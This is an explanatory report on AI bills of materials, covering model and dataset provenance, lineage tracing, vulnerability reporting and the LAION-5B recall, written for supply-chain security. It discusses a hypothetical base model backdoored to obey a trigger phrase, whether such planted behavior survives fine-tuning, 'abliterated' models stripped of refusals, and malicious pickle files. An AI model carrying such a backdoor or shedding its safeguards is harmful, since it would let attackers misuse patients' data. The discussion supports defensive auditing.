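CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and lets the author attach a model card to it. Suppose Fernhill builds WardPlan's assistant on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The model is larkspur-chat-8b, and its publisher is an invented company called Larkspur Labs. A short entry, following the layout in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, might look like this:

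```
"components": [
  {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "publisher": "Larkspur Labs",
    "name": "larkspur-chat-8b",
    "version": "1.2",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/larkspur/larkspur-chat-8b@7c1f...02e9",
    "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4be0...c83d" } ],
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [
        { "type": "machine-learning-model",
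          "name": "larkspur-base-8b", "version": "1.0" }
      ]
    },
    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": {
        "task": "text-generation",
        "datasets": [ { "ref": "data-clinic-dialogues" } ]
      },
      "considerations": {
        "useCases": [ "Answering routine questions from patients" ],
        "technicalLimitations": [ "Tested only in English" ]
      }
    }
  },
  {
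    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "data-clinic-dialogues",
    "name": "Clinic Dialogues",
    "data": [ { "type": "dataset", "classification": "public" } ]
  }
]
```

The top half has a name, version, purl and hash, like the entry for image-decoder. The "ancestors" lines show that Larkspur made the model from an earlier one, larkspur-base-8b. The "datasets" line points to the separate entry for Clinic Dialogues at the bottom.

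A program could search thousands of such entries for models derived from larkspur-base-8b, or for a license that Fernhill's lawyers don't accept. The sentence about English would be of little use to a program, but a hospital with many Polish-speaking patients would want to read it. CycloneDX reserves standard names for a few details, such as the method of fine-tuning, so that suppliers who used the same method can describe it the same way.

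Most of this entry is optional too. In version 1.6, a CycloneDX file has only two required fields at the top level, the format's name and version. The current version recommends a model card for every model but doesn't require one, according to the documentation for SBoM, a programming library for the format. Larkspur could delete the model card, including the training data and the limitation, and the file would still pass a format check.

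### The G7's seven clusters

SPDX and CycloneDX specify how to record information. The G7's guidance of May 12, 2026 covers what information an AIBOM should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose members include CISA and Germany's cybersecurity agency, groups its "minimum elements" into seven clusters. These elements are in addition to the minimum for ordinary SBOMs.

| Cluster | Elements | What WardPlan 5's AIBOM might record |
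|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the AIBOM, when, and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The assistant's parts, and where patients' messages go |
| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, hash, lineage, training methods and license |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and license |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software that the assistant needs to run, and a link to a hardware list |
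| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and figures such as uptime |

The table adds up to 50 elements. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48. They doubt that a list can set a minimum when it is labeled "not mandatory" in its own text.

Some elements are much more precise than others. Anyone with a model's file can check whether the listed hash is correct. But "security controls" could mean encryption, limits on who can use the system, or filters that block malicious instructions to the model. Fernhill could fill in that element with the word "encryption", and a competitor could fill it in with ten pages.

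An author can also fill in several elements with a link. For training methods, the G7 suggests linking to documentation such as a model card, if it contains the information. The AIBOM would then save the hospital little more than a web search, since the hospital would still have to find the relevant passage in Larkspur's documentation.

The guidance is also inconsistent about missing information. It tells authors to write "unknown" if they lack a version number for the system or model, or can't compute the model's hash because they don't have the file. Declaring unknowns would be most useful for a dataset's origin and a model's training methods, which publishers often keep private, but the guidance gives no such instruction for them.

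The working group considered an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out. The group also accepts that users must connect the list to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

### What 97,940 generated AIBOMs contained

No survey like ENISA's seems to have counted how many suppliers give AIBOMs to their customers. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to prepare AIBOMs internally, but this is weak evidence of wider use. The largest study instead tested how complete an AIBOM would be if a tool generated it from public information.

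Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. They kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 84% of which generate text. They ran the OWASP AIBOM Generator on each one. This free tool reads a model's public page, tags and configuration files and writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format. The models' publishers neither wrote nor approved these AIBOMs.

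| Information | Share of AIBOMs that included it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and purl | 100% |
| License | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| At least one dataset | 39.35% |
| Training or model settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metrics | 0% |

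Nearly three quarters of the AIBOMs listed a license, probably because Hugging Face has a standard tag for it and because companies need to know the license before they use a model. Limitations are more important for safety, but finding them requires testing the model, which someone who fine-tunes a model over a weekend and shares it may never have done.

Models that had one kind of documentation tended to have others. Among models with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49% had a limitations entry, compared with 7% of models that had neither. The paper itself may not be the cause, since people who write one have usually tested their model and have text ready to copy.

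Publishers who leave out one field don't always leave out others. Of the 2,216 models that had a dataset and a paper but no license, 84% listed limitations, compared with 37% of similar models that had a license. A batch of models published from one template could explain this, but Erfan and colleagues don't examine the cause.

### How the tool calculates its score

The OWASP tool also gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories, works out what share of each category is present, and multiplies that share by a weight:

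```
category score = (fields present / fields in category) × weight
final score    = (sum of the five category scores) × penalty factor
```

The average model's score breaks down as follows:

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Component basics | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
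| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The average final score was 54.31, about 2.7 points lower, probably because of the penalty factor. The tool takes off 5% if an AIBOM lacks five or more fields it classes as important, and 10% or 20% if it lacks several it classes as critical. Erfan and colleagues don't report how often each penalty applied, but a 5% cut to every record would give 57.00 × 0.95 = 54.15. The actual average is slightly higher, so most records probably lost 5% and a few lost nothing.

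Erfan and colleagues describe an average of 54.31 as moderately complete. I think this is too generous, because a model gets most of its points whether or not the publisher has documented anything. No AIBOM in the study had less than 100% of the required fields, 40% of the metadata, 71.5% of the component basics or 50% of the external references. These minimums are worth:

```
20 + 8 + 14.3 + 5 = 47.3 points
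```

Every model therefore started with 47.3 points before penalties. The average before penalties was 57.0, so only 9.7 points came from information that varied between models, such as the license, datasets and limitations. The lowest final score was 46.6, less than eight points below the average final score.

The required fields were all complete because the tool fills them in itself. The four fields are the name of the format, its version, a serial number and the version of the file, and the tool would write them even for an empty page. A buyer who saw only that a model's AIBOM had "100% of required fields" would learn that the tool worked, but nothing about the model.

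Erfan and colleagues also found that model-card scores had the strongest correlation with the final score (0.888). This is mostly a result of how the final score is calculated, since the model card has the largest weight and two of the other four categories hardly varied.

### Empty fields and unreliable ones

The zeros in the results should be read as cautiously as the 100% figures. Not one of the 97,940 AIBOMs recorded an intended use, an evaluation metric or ethical considerations. It is hard to believe that no publisher of a popular model had written about any of these. The researchers had also collected evaluation metrics from Hugging Face before running the tool. The most likely explanation for at least some of the zeros is that the tool did not look for the information or could not recognize it.

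The same problem may affect the figure for descriptions. Nearly every AIBOM had some text in that field, but only 211 (0.22%) had anything beyond a placeholder. If the tool inserts the placeholder when it can't find a suitable sentence, that percentage depends on how well the tool extracts descriptions as well as on whether publishers wrote them.

Studies of SBOM generators deal with this by building a reference list and measuring recall. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 AIBOMs to check that they had copied the tool's scores correctly, but they didn't compare the AIBOMs with the original pages to see what the tool had missed. If someone read 200 randomly chosen pages and found an intended use on 80 of them, we would know that the tool had missed at least 80 answers that publishers had given. Without such a check, the percentages are best read as what this tool could extract, which may be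 well below what publishers disclose.

They could also overstate how much of the information is useful, because the tool checks whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true or specific. It would count both "This model may make mistakes" and "This model confuses 9 a.m. with 9 p.m. when patients write in the 12-hour format" as technical limitations, but only the second would help Fernhill decide whether to let the model reschedule appointments.

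High scores are not a sign of trustworthy origins either. The 269 models that shared the top score of 68.7 were mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but many were redistributed or compressed versions. Someone who copies a well-documented model can copy its documentation too, and the score doesn't show whether they changed the weights.

These findings apply only to public models with a moderate number of downloads. The study doesn't cover private models or models that companies offer only as an online service, and their documentation could be better or worse.

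### Filling in the fields by hand

People can understand some pages that a tool can't, so an alternative is to have someone fill in the AIBOM by hand. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that tried this. The team designed a form with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations, and used it on the laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models.

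They concluded that filling in the form by hand could not work on a large scale. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The available answers often relied on statements by the publisher that nobody else could verify. A completed form did not necessarily help readers understand a model's security.

Some of their proposed repairs are simple. Each answer would come with its source and a rating of the author's confidence, and "Undisclosed by publisher" would be an acceptable answer. They would also split the form between the two companies, since each could fill in only about half of a single form. Larkspur knows what data it used, while Fernhill knows which servers run the model and how often it installs updates.

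The team also compared its later framework for testing models with the two file formats. It found much overlap with SPDX 3.0 but little with CycloneDX 1.6, which it described as focused on software components. That judgment seems too harsh when applied to basic facts about a model, since CycloneDX has fields for a model's ancestors, datasets and test results. It is fairer when applied to the evidence the team cared about most, such as a record that a computer had blocked an unsafe model file.

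### Generating an AIBOM during development

A model's developers have information that never appears on its public page. A generator running inside their own systems could record it as they work. *AIGen*, by Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), is one attempt at this.

Suppose Fernhill fine-tunes larkspur-chat-8b on old appointment messages and records its training runs in MLflow, a common program for this. AIGen would first read a settings file in which Fernhill lists the sources for each field in order of preference. If one source failed, it would try the next. It would take the training settings and test results directly from MLflow. It could get other facts from Fernhill's code on GitHub, or from the pages for the model and data on Hugging Face and Kaggle, another sharing site. For descriptive fields, such as limitations, it would have a language model write a summary from the code and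 documentation. AIGen would output the result as an SPDX file.

When AIGen can't establish a license, it writes "NoAssertion", SPDX's standard way to make no claim, instead of guessing. That value doesn't show whether the license is unknown or withheld, a distinction CISA now asks for in ordinary SBOMs. If required fields are missing, AIGen logs them but still produces the file, so Fernhill would have to check the log for gaps before sending the AIBOM to a hospital.

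Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, where it filled in 124 fields. They rated 59% of the entries perfect and another 32% good, with only minor omissions. The remaining entries, about 11, had substantial gaps or factual errors. Entries taken directly from MLflow's records were consistently perfect. The language model did well when the code or documentation stated the information clearly, but it sometimes invented details or missed context in long files. Limitations were particularly hard to fill in because the information was often not in any of the files.

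This is a better test than counting filled fields because the researchers judged whether the entries were correct. But it is small, and it favors the tool because the researchers rated their own tool's output and had added MLflow to the projects' training code themselves. A company with patchy training records would probably get worse results. The researchers plan to test AIGen in a partner company's systems but have not yet reported doing so.

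The other generators take their information from different places, and their developers have tested different things.

| Generator | Where the information comes from | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AIBOM Generator | Public Hugging Face pages and files | Whether fields were present, for 97,940 models |
| ALOHA | Hugging Face model cards | Output for 312 models |
| AIGen | Training records, code and public pages | Quality of 124 entries from eight projects |
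| AIBoMGen | The training process itself | How much it slows training |

Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that records file hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment during training, then signs the record. Pepe and colleagues say it causes a negligible slowdown. A record made during training is harder to falsify later than one written from memory. But the signature covers only what the tool observed, so it can't confirm claims about what the model can safely do.

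None of these tests compared different generators on the same models, so nobody can yet say which is most accurate. The AIGen results suggest that developers who keep good records can produce much of an AIBOM automatically. Fernhill could do this for its own fine-tuning, but for the months of training that Larkspur had already done, it would depend on whatever Larkspur chose to publish.

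## What changes when the component is a set of model weights

Even if Larkspur published everything it knew, the hospital would still have to use the information. With an SBOM, the hospital can identify exactly which version of image-decoder it has, look for reported flaws and find a release that fixes them. All three steps are harder with model weights, although SBOMs still work well for the ordinary software around them.

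### Unsafe files and the software that opens them

A model is distributed as one or more files, and some file formats can hold executable code as well as weights. The best known is pickle, a Python format common among models built with the PyTorch framework. An attacker can put code in a pickle file that runs as soon as someone loads the model. If a Fernhill developer loaded such a file on a build server, the attacker could steal the server's keys.

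This is a familiar software problem with known remedies. Developers can switch to safetensors, a format that holds weights but no executable code, and model hubs scan uploaded files. Nathanson and colleagues tested two such protections on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their loading program rejected a file in an unsafe format. It also rejected a file after they changed a single byte, because the hash no longer matched.

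An SBOM is even better suited to flaws in the software that loads the weights. If one version of PyTorch opened files unsafely, the flaw could have a CVE, a range of affected versions and a fix, like the flaw in image-decoder. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks every software package an AI program uses against two vulnerability databases. The paper reports that 96.2% of the tool's matches were correct in a simulated research environment. The tool also records the model's hash, but it looks up CVEs only for the software packages.

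Malicious model files are harder to fit into the CVE system. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow an entry for a legitimate product that someone has altered to make it malicious, but not for general-purpose malicious code. A maliciously altered copy of larkspur-chat-8b could therefore qualify, while a malicious file that an attacker uploaded under a new name might not. The hospital could still find either file if someone published its hash.

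### Names and hashes

Model names are poor identifiers. Friedman and Leiserson point out that organizations reuse and abbreviate them, and Nathanson and colleagues count look-alike names among the threats to AI supply chains. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 93% of model names on Hugging Face contain no version.

Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files, so a developer can request an exact revision. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined the code that projects use to load models and found that only 12% of projects specified a revision, according to Banyongrakkul and colleagues. The others normally get whichever revision is newest. If WardPlan 5 downloaded its model during installation, two hospitals that installed it a month apart could end up with different weights.

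A hash identifies the weights precisely, but it can find only exact copies. Saving the same numbers in another file format produces a different hash. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, compared a full-precision model with one compressed to 4 bits. The researchers had the compressed model's hash but couldn't verify that both models came from the same revision, so they couldn't attribute the differences between them to compression alone.

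### Hosted models

If WardPlan's assistant sent each message to a model on a provider's servers, neither Fernhill nor the hospital would have a file to hash. They would know the model only by the name in Fernhill's code.

That name may not refer to a fixed model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor programming practices, gives the example of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, where "gpt-4o" is an alias that the provider can point to newer versions and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is one dated version. If WardPlan used the alias, its behavior could change without Fernhill editing any code. According to *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), the provider can change the weights, its own instructions to the model, or the safety filters.

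Fernhill should therefore use the dated name and put it in the AIBOM. The hospital would still have to trust the provider to keep the model behind that name unchanged. Fernhill could look for changes by sending the same 200 test messages every night and comparing the answers. This would miss any change that didn't affect those answers, and normal variation in the model's answers would cause some false alarms.

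### Following a warning through three changes

With an open-weight model, the hospital has a file, but it may have been derived through several steps from the model named in a warning. Suppose Fernhill wants a model small enough to run on a hospital's own server. It finds clinic-mix-8b-q4, which a hobbyist made from larkspur-chat-8b and another model. The table traces three of the model's billions of weights.

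| Model | Origin | Three of its weights | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| larkspur-base-8b | Larkspur trained it from scratch | 0.31, −0.84, 1.27 | a417...60fe |
| larkspur-chat-8b | Larkspur fine-tuned the base model | 0.33, −0.80, 1.25 | 4be0...c83d |
| heron-health-8b | A university fine-tuned the base model | 0.25, −0.82, 1.31 | 72d9...1b05 |
| clinic-mix-8b | A hobbyist averaged the two fine-tuned models | 0.29, −0.81, 1.28 | e83c...94a2 |
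| clinic-mix-8b-q4 | The hobbyist compressed the mixture to 4 bits | 0.2, −0.8, 1.2 | 05fb...d7c6 |

The fourth row is a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. In the last row, each weight is stored in 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. Here the values are 0.2 apart, so 0.29 becomes 0.2. Real compression methods are more elaborate, but they also replace precise numbers with coarser ones.

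Now suppose researchers discover that someone tampered with larkspur-base-8b so that it does whatever the sender asks whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. An attacker could use the phrase to move other patients' appointments. A warning gives the base model's name and hash, but the hospital's AIBOM lists clinic-mix-8b-q4, so neither matches.

Only a lineage record can connect the two. The hospital's tool would have to follow it from the compressed model to the mixture, then to larkspur-chat-8b or heron-health-8b, and finally to the base model. If the hobbyist didn't name the mixture's parents, the tool can't trace the lineage back past the mixture.

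Lineage differs from the dependency links in an SBOM. Image-decoder remains a separate piece of code inside WardPlan, so a scanner might find it even if Fernhill forgot to list it. The base model is not a separate part of clinic-mix-8b-q4, and none of the three weights in the table has kept its original value. Fernhill also can't swap in a corrected base model. Larkspur would have to release one, and others would then have to repeat the fine-tuning, merging and compression.

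### Whether descendants inherit a flaw

This tracing is worthwhile only if a planted behavior can survive the changes. Experiments have found that some planted behaviors survive fine-tuning, while further training can weaken or remove others. Survival is plausible because fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. If the new training examples never include the odd phrase, they do little to train away the model's response to it. Whether a behavior survives depends on the behavior and the later training, so no single survival rate applies to every descendant.

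A lineage match should therefore prompt a test. If the warning includes the phrase, Fernhill can send it to clinic-mix-8b-q4 a few hundred times and see what happens. If the warning omits the phrase to avoid helping attackers, Fernhill can't run that test and may have to choose another model as a precaution. Fernhill also can't use reachability analysis to rule out the flaw, because the behavior comes from the weights as a whole rather than from one function that WardPlan might never call.

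Descendants can also inherit ordinary traits, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) argues that a model's lineage helps predict its performance. But good qualities don't always carry over. Two of the models in *The Entanglement Wall* have "abliterated" in their names, a label for models altered to stop them refusing requests. One descends from Meta's Llama 3.1. A buyer who saw Llama 3.1 in its lineage record and relied on Meta's safety tests would be badly misled.

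### How much lineage model hubs record

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parents, and many do. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million parent-child links. These totals don't show how many links are missing. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combines several kinds of metadata to trace models up to February 2026, because a single field could leave out the parent.

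Even when publishers name a parent model, they often don't give the method of reuse, which is the process that turned the parent into the child, such as fine-tuning or merging. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that publishers had left more than half of the entries for license and method of reuse empty.

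The researchers then trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file. People who adapt a model tend to remove some general settings from this file and add others, such as settings for compression. With the predictions filled in, the researchers could trace the methods for 131,788 chains, more than four times the earlier 31,795. The 75.9% expansion reported in the paper's summary is actually the share of the final total that had been hidden before.

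These predictions give a good idea of how much is missing, but they are weaker evidence than a publisher's own record. A correct prediction that someone had fine-tuned clinic-mix-8b might still not identify the data they used. Merges complicate matters further because a model can have several parents, each with parents of its own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that this turns a family tree into a more complex graph.

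Researchers can also look for signs of shared ancestry in models' outputs. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compares the pictures that 18 image models generated from the same 400 captions. Models that were closely related in the documented family tree tended to have similar "fingerprints", but the correlation was only 0.46, where 1 would mean that the rankings by relatedness and by fingerprint similarity agreed perfectly. A method like this could help Fernhill check a suspicious claim about a model's origin, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the record.

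### Warnings about a tendency

The advisory for image-decoder describes faulty code that either is or isn't in the hospital's copy, whereas a model's flaw is often a tendency. Suppose larkspur-chat-8b reveals another patient's appointment time in reply to 3% of requests phrased in a particular way. The rate might change with the language of the message, Fernhill's instructions to the model, or the setting that controls how random its replies are. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which concerns the reporting of AI flaws, says that models "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states".

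A flaw like this is easy to miss. A tester who sent 50 such messages would have about a 22% chance of seeing no leak at all (0.97 to the 50th power). It is also hard to fix completely. Larkspur might train the model further and reduce the rate to 0.5%, but the extra training could change other behavior, and some leaks would remain. A useful warning would have to look rather different from an ordinary advisory:

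```
Model        larkspur-chat-8b 1.2; descendants not yet tested
Problem      reveals other patients' appointment times
Measured     30 of 1,000 test messages in English, default settings
Reduced in   version 1.3 (5 of 1,000 messages)
Precaution   give the model only the current patient's records
```

The last line is the closest thing to a patch, because a model that has no access to other patients' appointments can't reveal them, however it tends to behave. Fernhill would have to apply it in WardPlan's code.

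### Whether vulnerability catalogues accept models

The CVE Program applies the same rules to AI models as to other products. The organizations that assign CVE numbers may not grant or refuse one solely because a product uses AI. The flaw must still be an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. A model that leaks appointment times might qualify, but one that gives poor advice probably wouldn't.

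The rules also call for a single CVE when several products are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code. If the assigning organization is unsure whether they share that code, each product should get its own CVE. It is unclear how this applies to a model and its descendants, whose weights are similar but not identical. Read literally, the rule could produce a separate CVE for every affected descendant of larkspur-base-8b.

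Most entries concern the software around a model. The CVE Board's AI working group reported that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). It also generally doesn't assign numbers to problems on its own servers. Customers don't need to install a fix for these, but a hospital might still want to know that its assistant had been leaking data the month before.

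Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, appears in the CVE catalogue. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 29 CVEs with this label. The latest, from November 2026, concerns an application whose chat assistant could reveal its hidden instructions. That is very few compared with the more than 100,000 CVEs published in 2026, although some relevant entries may lack the label. Classification is unsettled. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, updated in April 2026, contains only four entries and says it is still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them.

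NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the focus on surrounding software. It argues that any model can leak training data or be manipulated by adversarial prompts, so a CVE issued against one model for these weaknesses gives users nothing to act on. NVIDIA says the application should control who can query the model and what the model can reveal. It allows one possible exception for weights deliberately poisoned to plant a behavior, because users could identify and track those weights.

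NVIDIA is right about weaknesses that all models share, but a model can also be unusually bad in a specific way. If larkspur-chat-8b leaked far more than similar models, Fernhill could respond to a warning by choosing another model, even if Larkspur never released a fix. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of a catalogue of flaws.

The alternatives to CVE are limited. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts reports about models and datasets, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023. *FLARE-AI* proposes better coordination because one flaw can affect several companies' models. Many companies also aren't ready to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting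 vulnerabilities. Only 17% made clear which reports about AI they would accept.

### How software projects update their models

A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source Python projects that use models from Hugging Face. The projects changed their models in 14.4% of the pairs and their ordinary software libraries in 38.1%.

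| Change | Share of model changes | Share of library changes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removal | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacement with a different one | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version update | Not measured | 38.9% |

Projects usually fix a flaw in a library by updating to a newer version. The researchers couldn't track these updates for models because so few model names include a version, but they found that projects seldom removed a model after adding it. In projects where the number of models grew, it typically doubled, so a flawed model could easily stay in use alongside newer ones.

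Developers rarely documented security as a reason for their changes. The researchers sorted the documented reasons for changing a model into 20 groups, none of which concerned a security flaw in the model. For libraries, developers cited security or policy in three of the 60 changes they explained. Developers may have had few warnings about models to act on. They also documented only 38% of their model changes, compared with 67% of a sample of library changes, so the study could have missed some security reasons.

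The study probably missed some model updates too, because it compared the names in each project's code. A project that doesn't specify a revision can receive new weights under the same name without changing its code. It would then get corrected models automatically, but also maliciously altered ones.

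## What changes when the component is a dataset

A model can also inherit a problem from its training data. Larkspur's AIBOM names a dataset called Clinic Dialogues. Suppose the dataset's compilers announce that one release accidentally includes real patients' messages. Fernhill would want to know whether Larkspur trained on that release, and what anyone could do about the finished model. For a library, a name and version number would normally answer the first question, but many datasets have no fixed version, and some don't even have fixed contents.

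### What a hash can fix

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages or pictures separately. Suppose two developers do this a year apart. In between, one website closes, and an attacker buys another site's expired domain and puts new pictures there. A hash of the list would be the same for both developers, even though they trained on different pictures.

The compiler can fix part of this with a manifest, a file with one line for each item:

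```
address                            SHA-256        collected
example.org/photos/ward-3.jpg      91ac...07de    2022-08-14
example.net/clinic/entrance.png    c3f0...8b12    2022-08-14
```

A developer who downloads ward-3.jpg and gets a hash that differs from the recorded one knows that the picture has changed and can leave it out. But the hash can't restore the original. Restoring it requires a dated snapshot of the dataset's contents, which takes far more storage than hashes and may need the copyright owners' permission.

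Other datasets are filtered mixtures. Larkspur might start with one release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then delete advertising and duplicates and add three copies of Clinic Dialogues to give it more influence. A hash of the result would identify the mixture but not its sources. Fernhill would also need a lineage record that lists the version of each source, the filters and the proportions. Friedman and Leiserson think suppliers can already record a dataset's name, version, license and immediate supplier. They consider origin, lineage and processing history much harder to record, partly because a supplier may not know what earlier owners did to the data.

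WardPlan 5's assistant might also search a live document store, such as the hospital's clinic timetables, and add the passages it finds to the model's input. Staff edit these documents every day, so a hash in the AIBOM would soon be out of date. The hospital could instead keep dated snapshots and log which version of a document the assistant used for each answer. If an old timetable sent patients to the wrong clinic, staff could find and replace it, and the assistant would use the new one for its next answer. This is about as easy as replacing a faulty library, and much easier than removing something a model has already learned.

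### The LAION-5B recall

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He checked for matches in child protection organizations' databases of hashes of known abuse images, using both ordinary hashes and PhotoDNA, a tool that can still recognize an image after someone has resized it. He also used classifiers to look for images not yet in the databases.

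The researchers did not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to child protection organizations, which confirmed them where possible. According to 404 Media, there were 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally validated.

LAION (2024), the nonprofit that compiled the list, withdrew it on December 19, 2023, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had heard about the findings from the press only a day before publication. Researchers who find a software flaw usually give the supplier time to fix it before publishing, and LAION wanted the same practice for datasets.

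LAION could do the cleanup because it had computed a hash for every image in March 2023, so that users could detect images an attacker had swapped. It compared those hashes with more than 16 million from child protection organizations in the UK and Canada, plus some from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them, and released the cleaned list as Re-LAION-5B on August 30, 2024.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but this holds only for images the organizations already knew about, and the hashes may have missed some of those. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied matched LAION's records, perhaps because some pictures had changed between LAION's download and his.

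LAION could not clean other people's copies of the old list, but the owners could compare their copies with Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry missing from it. If LAION had removed only the links to suspected abuse, this comparison could have given people a short list of links to illegal images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other links, so nobody can tell from the comparison which few thousand led to suspected abuse.

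### What a user could have learned from a dataset field

Suppose Fernhill had been using an image generator to illustrate patient leaflets in December 2023. If the generator's AIBOM had listed LAION-5B, Fernhill could have flagged the generator for investigation on the day of the withdrawal. The AIBOMs of most public models would not have made this possible, since only 39.35% of those that Erfan and colleagues generated named any dataset.

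The dataset's name would not have shown whether the generator had learned from the illegal images. Its developers might have used a different part of the list, or some links might have been dead when they downloaded the images. To find out, they would have needed a record of the images they used.

The problem came up again in 2025 with NudeNet, a dataset for training software to detect nudity. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the dataset contained more than 700,000 images, including over 120 of known victims. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Without lineage records, someone would have to read those papers to find out which models were affected.

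### Remedies for a trained model

Fernhill can remove the flaw in image-decoder by rebuilding WardPlan with a corrected version. But when LAION cleaned its list, models already trained on the old one did not change. A developer could train a new model from scratch on the cleaned data, which would remove the influence of the deleted images but could cost as much as the original training. Training the old model further or filtering its outputs would be cheaper but less certain to work.

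The developer could also withdraw the model. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". An older version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it on August 29, 2024, and described this as a planned retirement of research models that nobody was maintaining. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

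Clean data would not have prevented every abuse of these models either. The child safety group Thorn warns in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that criminals can also fine-tune a model to produce such images. A dataset field would not help anyone find a model misused in this way unless the person who fine-tuned it disclosed the data.

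### How much detail each use needs

A recall is only one reason to ask about training data, and other uses need different amounts of detail.

| Use | Question about larkspur-chat-8b | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Did it learn from a withdrawn dataset? | Names and versions, including those inside a mixture |
| Licensing | Did Larkspur have permission to use the data? | Each source and its license |
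| Privacy | Did the data include a particular patient's messages? | A search of the records |
| Poisoning | Did an attacker plant harmful examples? | The records, and who supplied each one |
| Contaminated tests | Had the model already seen the test questions? | A search of the text, or the latest collection date |

A dataset's name can be enough to answer a licensing question. If the license for Clinic Dialogues forbids commercial use, Fernhill's lawyers can find that out by looking up the name. Web data is more complicated because the license from whoever compiled the dataset may not cover other people's work. LAION released its new list under a permissive software license, but the list contains only links, and the pictures they lead to belong to others.

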